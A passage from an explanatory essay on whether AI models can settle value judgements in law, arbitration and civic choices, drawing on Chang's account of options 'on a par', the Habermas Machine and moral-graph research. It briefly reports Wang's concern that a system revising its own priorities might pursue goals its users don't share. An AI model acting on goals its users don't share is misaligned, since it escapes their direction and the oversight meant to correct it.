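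If Dworkin is right, nobody can interpret a hard case without making a value judgement. A system that holds no values could still make a detached statement, as Raz's lawyer does, and say that from the point of view of American law a murderer should not inherit. This works as long as the law already contains the principle and gives it enough weight. When two readings fit the earlier decisions equally well, there is no settled point of view to report, and whoever chooses between them has to decide what makes one better.

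Textualists reject Dworkin's account, partly because they don't want judges to rule by their own moral views. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that textualists make value judgements anyway and that using a model hides them. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that a model could match public opinion closely, so its case doesn't depend on the instability that other researchers found.

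Pruss and Allen's main example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, and under that definition the sign would ban baby strollers. Someone who considers what harm the rule is meant to prevent will probably let the strollers in. The answer depends on how much context the reader takes into account, and Pruss and Allen argue that choosing the context is a value judgement. A judge who gives a model only the word "vehicle" has made that choice without defending it, and she makes a different choice if she also mentions the toddlers in the playground.

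The same choice divided the US Supreme Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which asked whether a 1964 ban on firing people "because of" their sex protected gay and transgender workers. Justice Neil Gorsuch held that it did, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for it. Justice Samuel Alito objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read the law that way. Both claimed to be following the law's ordinary meaning. A perfect simulation of readers in 1964 could have confirmed Alito's claim about what they thought, but it could not have settled whether their expectations should limit what the words require.

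Pruss and Allen also point out that textualists look for what a text conveys to *reasonable* readers, and reasonableness is an evaluative standard. This part of their argument is less convincing, because a textualist could reply that "reasonable" only excludes people who misread the sentence or don't know the language, much as a pollster discards forms filled in at random. Their point about context is harder to answer, because facts about readers can't determine which of those facts a judge should use.

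Pruss and Allen accept that rulings might be more consistent if judges all agreed to use one model and one standard question, but they think this would move the value judgements to the people who built the model and chose its training text. A judge who picks a convenient dictionary definition at least makes a choice that an opponent can see and attack. If a model favours the narrow sense of "vehicle" because of how a contractor rated its answers two years earlier, neither the parties nor the judge can find that out.

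Arbel and Hoffman concede part of this. Discussing the flood policy, they write that the decision whether words are close enough in meaning is "ultimately a normative one which judges must make". Pruss and Allen draw a similar line. They expect judges to use models as flawed evidence about a word like "vehicle", but think a model should never decide whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule. A judge can easily go from the first use to the second. In *Deleon*, Newsom asked only for a definition, but in *Snell* he also asked whether installing a trampoline was landscaping, which was nearly the whole dispute over the policy.

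### Why a judge's reading binds

A reading of a legal text doesn't bind anyone just because it is excellent. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the same result as the Court in 27. He often found its reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that he can't use the Court's decisions to show that Claude is accurate and also prefer Claude where the two disagree. He needs his own standard of good judging, and other people would have to accept it.

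They also deny that persuasive reasons are enough. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with some of his formulas. A correct proof is valid even if it comes from a goddess, because anyone can check it. But if a judge wrote a flawless opinion and later admitted that she had chosen the winner by letting her pet octopus pick between two boxes of food, nobody would accept the ruling. A jury gives no reasons, and people accept its verdict because of who the jurors are and how they reach it.

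In a hard case, a good lawyer can write a respectable opinion for either side, and so can a model. Proofs are different, because a theorem can't have sound proofs both that it is true and that it is false. Readers who check the reasons in a legal opinion still won't learn why this side won and not the other, so the parties need some assurance from outside the text about how the decision-maker chose.

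Grimmelman and colleagues take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties or whether a machine could have them. They think authority comes from a social process that people recognise as legitimate. On that view, proving that a model holds values wouldn't entitle it to decide cases, since many wise people with good values aren't judges. A model shown to hold no values could still be allowed to decide them if people came to accept a process that included it. For now, models have no settled place in that process. Scher argues that a judge who consults one may be breaking the rule against private communications about a case.

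### An arbitrator trained on past awards

Arbitration already lets people choose who will decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes argued on paper, without a hearing. The association trained it on human arbitrators' awards from earlier construction cases. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft before the award becomes final.

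Construction disputes involve value judgements too. Suppose a builder finishes a warehouse five weeks late after a wet spring, and the owner refuses to make the last payment. Someone has to decide whether the delay was reasonable and whether the work was good enough. A system trained on past awards can estimate how experienced arbitrators would weigh the rain against the deadline. If its estimate is good, the system applies the industry's values without needing any of its own. It is less useful if the builder argues that arbitrators have been too hard on builders for years, because he is objecting to the awards it learned from.

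The award's authority comes mainly from the parties' consent. The builder and the owner may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap decision to a slightly better one, since the money is theirs. Human review adds someone who can answer for the result, which a machine can't do if Sparrow and Flenady are right about responsibility. But review adds little if the reviewer approves whatever the system drafts. In the UK studies of everyday dilemmas, people's answers moved towards an AI's advice even after they had seen it produce nonsense, so the association would need to check how often its reviewers change an award.

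Consent is weaker when it comes from a clause in a form that nobody reads. Grimmelman and colleagues describe Arbitrus.ai, a commercial system whose makers argue that automation will outcompete all human arbitrators. The makers tested it on 100 invented disputes, with briefs written by a language model. People checked that the authorities it cited existed and were relevant, and that its rulings resolved the whole dispute. A ruling could pass all these checks and still favour the wrong side. A company might put such a system into its standard terms because it is cheap, and a customer who wanted the product would have little choice but to accept it.

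Criminal cases don't rest on consent. Deleon never agreed to let anyone decide what "physically restrained" meant, and the state could lengthen his sentence whether he accepted the reading or not. If a court had relied on a model for that reading, it would have had to defend the reading itself, including any judgement about whether holding someone at gunpoint is bad enough in the same way as tying them up. It could not have told him that he had chosen the method, as the association can tell a builder.

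## Asking a model to settle what is worth more

A builder and a warehouse owner can let a model decide who pays, because it can apply their contract and past rulings in the industry. A town that can afford either to restore its old theatre or to open a clinic may have no such standards for a model to apply. The residents could still ask it which is worth more, but how it can help depends on why they disagree.

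### Three kinds of dispute

Some disputes about worth rest on a disagreement about facts. Suppose half of a town thinks a clinic would spare sick people a forty-mile drive, and the other half thinks no doctor would come to work there. Both halves may care equally about the sick. A model could look up how well similar towns have recruited doctors, and that might settle the dispute.

In other disputes, people share a value but apply it inconsistently. A councillor opposes the theatre because public money should go where the need is greatest, yet last year she voted to resurface the golf club's car park. A model that had the council's minutes could point out the inconsistency in a detached statement, without sharing her principle. But it couldn't tell her how to resolve it. She might drop her objection to the theatre or decide that resurfacing the car park was a mistake.

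People may also want different things for their own sake. One resident wants a place where the town watches plays together, even if nobody is healthier or richer for it. Her neighbour thinks health should come first as long as anyone is ill. They could agree on every fact and both be consistent, as Ana and Ben were about the bridge job. A model could look for a plan that gives each of them most of what they want, such as a smaller clinic in the theatre's disused wing. If no such plan exists, more facts won't produce an answer.

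Most real disputes are partly about facts and partly about values. One way to separate the two is to ask each side to suppose that the other is right about the facts, and see whether they still disagree. A model could do this with thousands of residents. This matters because a model that mistakes a clash of values for a factual dispute will present its own choice between those values as a factual finding.

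### Theatre or clinic

Suppose the town scores both projects out of 10 on two values.

| | Community life | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 8 | 2 |
| Clinic | 2 | 6 |

Let w be the weight on health, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on community life.

Theatre = 8(1 − w) + 2w = 8 − 6w

Clinic = 2(1 − w) + 6w = 2 + 4w

The totals are equal when 8 − 6w = 2 + 4w, which gives w = 0.6. The clinic has the higher total when w is above 0.6, and the theatre does when w is below it.

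Computers can do the same for much harder choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys raise the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and identified those that were worse than another policy on every measure. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers, because no simulation could determine how many deaths a fairer geographic distribution was worth.

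Even the scores depend on the scorer. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. The models disagreed on whether the rating should be positive or negative for 48% of the texts, and for 29% when they ranked texts against one another instead. If another scorer gave the theatre 6 for community life, the threshold in the town's dispute would drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

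### Where the weight could come from

The residents are the obvious source for the weights. Suppose there are only five, and three give health a weight of 0.7 while two give it 0.2. The town still needs a rule for combining these weights, and different rules give different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Each resident votes for the project that wins on their own weight | Clinic, by 3 to 2 |
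| Average the weights, which gives 0.5 | Theatre, by 5 points to 4 |
| Protect whoever is least satisfied | Theatre, whose lowest total for any resident is 3.8, against 2.8 for the clinic |
| Use a system's default of, say, 0.65 | Clinic, by 4.6 points to 4.1 |

Averaging rewards exaggeration. If the three who favour health claim a weight of 1 instead of 0.7, the average rises to 0.68 and the clinic wins. A vote avoids this, but it ignores that the two theatre lovers care more about the outcome, if it is possible to compare how much different people care. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise both difficulties about adding up people's preferences in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Choosing a rule is also a value judgement, so a system that applies one without disclosing it is not neutral.

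It can also be hard to learn a single resident's weight. Forcing people, like models, to choose between pairs of options can make them appear to have a preference they don't have. According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), the standard formulas for inferring preferences from such choices are justified only on assumptions under which being indifferent or torn makes no difference to how people choose.

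A more radical objection is that there is no right weight to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI. But people can often rank things without a common measure. In an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, no unit measures both apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly adds more to a life. Chang thinks that hard choices are hard for another reason.

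### Neither better nor equal

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sets up her small-improvement argument by asking the reader to taste a slice of apple pie and a bowl of lemon sorbet and judge only which tastes better to them now.

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
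4. If plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet.
5. So plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

Chang says the two desserts are on a par. They are similar enough in tastiness that a generous slice of pie would be better than a thimbleful of sorbet. But they are good in such different ways that neither is better overall, and they aren't equally good either. She thinks choices between careers, homes and partners are often like this.

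A formula with one exact weight can never show that two options are on a par, because it always produces a winner or a tie. Wang suggests using several weights, one for each reasonable way of balancing the values, and calling a choice hard when they produce different winners. Suppose the council thinks any weight on health from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. The theatre wins at 0.5 and the clinic at 0.7. A donor then offers better seats, which raises the theatre's score for community life to 8.5. The weight above which the clinic wins rises only to about 0.62, so the better seats don't settle the choice, just as the whipped cream didn't settle the choice of dessert. Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable.

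Others hold that every choice has a right answer and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know it. Wang calls this epistemicism and reports that it is a minority view among philosophers. Suppose the true weight on health is 0.61. Then the clinic was slightly better before the donor's offer, and the theatre is slightly better after it. The council can't detect either fact, so it wrongly concludes that the offer made no difference. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because the council's inability to rank the options comes from its ignorance rather than from the options themselves. A sufficiently wise adviser could tell the town what to do.

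Chang answers that we know how a dessert tastes to us, and that if the cream is too slight an improvement to notice, we can add more. This is convincing for desserts. She extends it to larger choices by arguing that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better. That is less convincing for the theatre and the clinic, because nobody has the same authority over what is good for a town as over what tastes good to them. But an epistemicist who claims that there is an exact true weight needs to explain what makes it true.

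### Committing on someone else's behalf

When options are on a par, Chang thinks people can settle the choice by commitment. A student torn between law and philosophy can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a reason for choosing it that she didn't have before. She could also drift into law because it pleases her parents. Neither response is irrational, but only commitment makes it true that she has most reason to take one path. Epistemicists don't need such a power, since they think she already had most reason to choose one of them, or the two were exactly equal.

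If Chang is right, nobody can commit for anyone else. She describes commitments as "solo activities of the will", unlike promises, which need someone to accept them. A father who commits himself to his daughter's legal career doesn't give her the reason to pursue it that her own commitment would, and neither does a model that picks law for her. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that developers must train AI to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, though she accepts that this will be expensive.

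A council can still decide for a town because residents, like parties to an arbitration, can consent to a decision without endorsing it. A town could also let a model choose between a theatre and a clinic. If the model chose the clinic, the choice might be legitimate, but that wouldn't make the clinic worth more than the theatre.

It isn't practical for a system to hand every hard choice back to its users. Wang points out that a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passengers whenever safety and comfort conflict. It could choose at random, which is fine for small matters but seems wrong for grave ones. Or it could revise its own priorities, as people do when they think through a hard choice. Wang argues that no current system can do this as autonomously as a person can, and that a system that could might pursue goals its users don't share.

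The retired engineer's case is slightly different because she has already made her choice. If the bridges and the evenings were on a par, no fact settles whether the career was worth it. Chang writes about choices still to be made, but perhaps the engineer can also stand behind the life she has had. A model could help her see that she can do this, but it couldn't do it for her.

### A machine that drafts common ground

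A model may be more useful for helping people reach agreement than for choosing between them. Public deliberation can work, but it is slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recount how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States reworked the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables, but the process took twenty years.

The best-known attempt to speed this up is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member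 would rank them, and the system used those predictions as votes to select the leading drafts. Members then ranked these drafts themselves, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions.

In each of 75 groups, the researchers also gave one participant some training as a mediator and a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and the machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed its statements more after the researchers allowed for length.

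Deliberation also brought people's positions closer together. The gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a proposal grew by about 8 percentage points on average. It didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. However, views converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won, so the procedure may matter more than the machine.

People with minority views made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. This weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own positions moved towards the majority on average. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, and the minority in 20–26%. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't move.

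These are good results for a system built on a now very old model, but they measure only whether people endorse a statement. The five residents might all endorse a paragraph saying the town needs both good health care and a lively centre, even though the town has money for only one building. The researchers accept that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". A fair description can be valuable, since people who see their view stated fairly may accept losing a vote, but the town still has to vote.

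Some critics object to the goal of consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a generator of consensus produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that Habermas never held that discussion should aim at consensus, so optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. The participants wrote, criticised and ranked, but they never spoke to one another. Hearing a neighbour describe driving her feverish son forty miles at night may make a theatre lover care about the clinic in a way that a fair summary wouldn't.

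A Korean experiment suggests that it also matters who appears to be speaking. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it paraphrased the juniors' private messages and mixed them with its own points, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored even though the AI had passed on their views.

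Two other problems limit how many people such systems can include. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI, so those who join may not be typical. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator is, participants still have to read, write and come back. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative might report that a resident puts a weight of 0.7 on health, but if Chang is right, it couldn't make a commitment that the resident hadn't made.

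### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to reconcile people's values without averaging them or putting them to a vote. They define a value as a criterion that people use when making choices and that isn't merely instrumental, such as whether a restaurant is quiet enough for a real talk with an old friend.

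They first asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to one of three users, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Many people began with slogans, so an interviewing chatbot asked what they had paid attention to when they faced similar choices, and wrote up their answers as a "values card". A person who started with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl decide without imposing an agenda.

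Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a high-ranking value.

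This ranking can identify experience without anyone defining who the experts are. Among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, though it fell slightly when the researchers counted votes instead.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. Klingefjord and colleagues think most conflicts disappeared because people had started from slogans, or because their values suited different situations. Other conflicts ended when both sides accepted a third value as wiser than their own. About 4% of cases remained unresolved, and for these the graph gives no recommendation.

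The method offers a way to avoid the regress of justification, because each arrow needs only a reason for thinking one value wiser than another, not a final justification for everything. Its weak point is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A simple check would be to show other participants an equally good story for the opposite change. If they also agreed that the character had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

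Such interviews might show that the town's theatre supporters mostly want a place for lonely people to meet, which a clinic with a good café could partly provide. But if they want plays and their neighbours want doctors, the dispute is probably one of the 4%.

### One default, many towns

Suppose two hundred towns face the same choice with the same scores. If each uses its own residents' weights, some will restore theatres and others will open clinics. If they all ask one model whose default weight on health is 0.65, all two hundred will open clinics. If an update then lowers the default to 0.55, the next two hundred will restore theatres, even though nobody in those towns has changed their mind. A council with odd priorities affects only one town, and its neighbours can learn from the result, but when every town makes the same choice, they have no other result to compare it with.

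Researchers can look for such defaults. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses a "winning rate", the share of everyday dilemmas in which a model favours one value when it conflicts with another. If "security and stability" wins 70 of 100 conflicts with "exploration and growth", that model will mostly encourage people to stay when they ask whether to leave a safe job.

But a model may not have a single default. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent rankings explains models' choices better than one ranking with random noise. Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time: theatre, clinic, library; clinic, library, theatre; and library, theatre, clinic. Two times in three, it will prefer the theatre to the clinic, and it will prefer the clinic to the library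 and the library to the theatre just as often. The answer a town received would then depend partly on which ranking was active and which pair of projects it asked about.

Using models from several companies would help less than it seems, since advanced models' survey answers reflect similar values. The UK experiments on advice suggest that councils can't rely on their own scepticism either.

Chang's worry extends beyond individual decisions. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she thinks that what people do in hard choices crucially determines what values they have. If so, a model that picks a building by ranking options that are really on a par could also, over the years, affect what kind of town people in two hundred places want to live in.

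A system could avoid much of this by reporting the threshold instead of a verdict. In the town's case, it could show the council that the clinic is the better choice if health matters more than one and a half times as much as community life. The councillors would then have to say in public whether they think it does.
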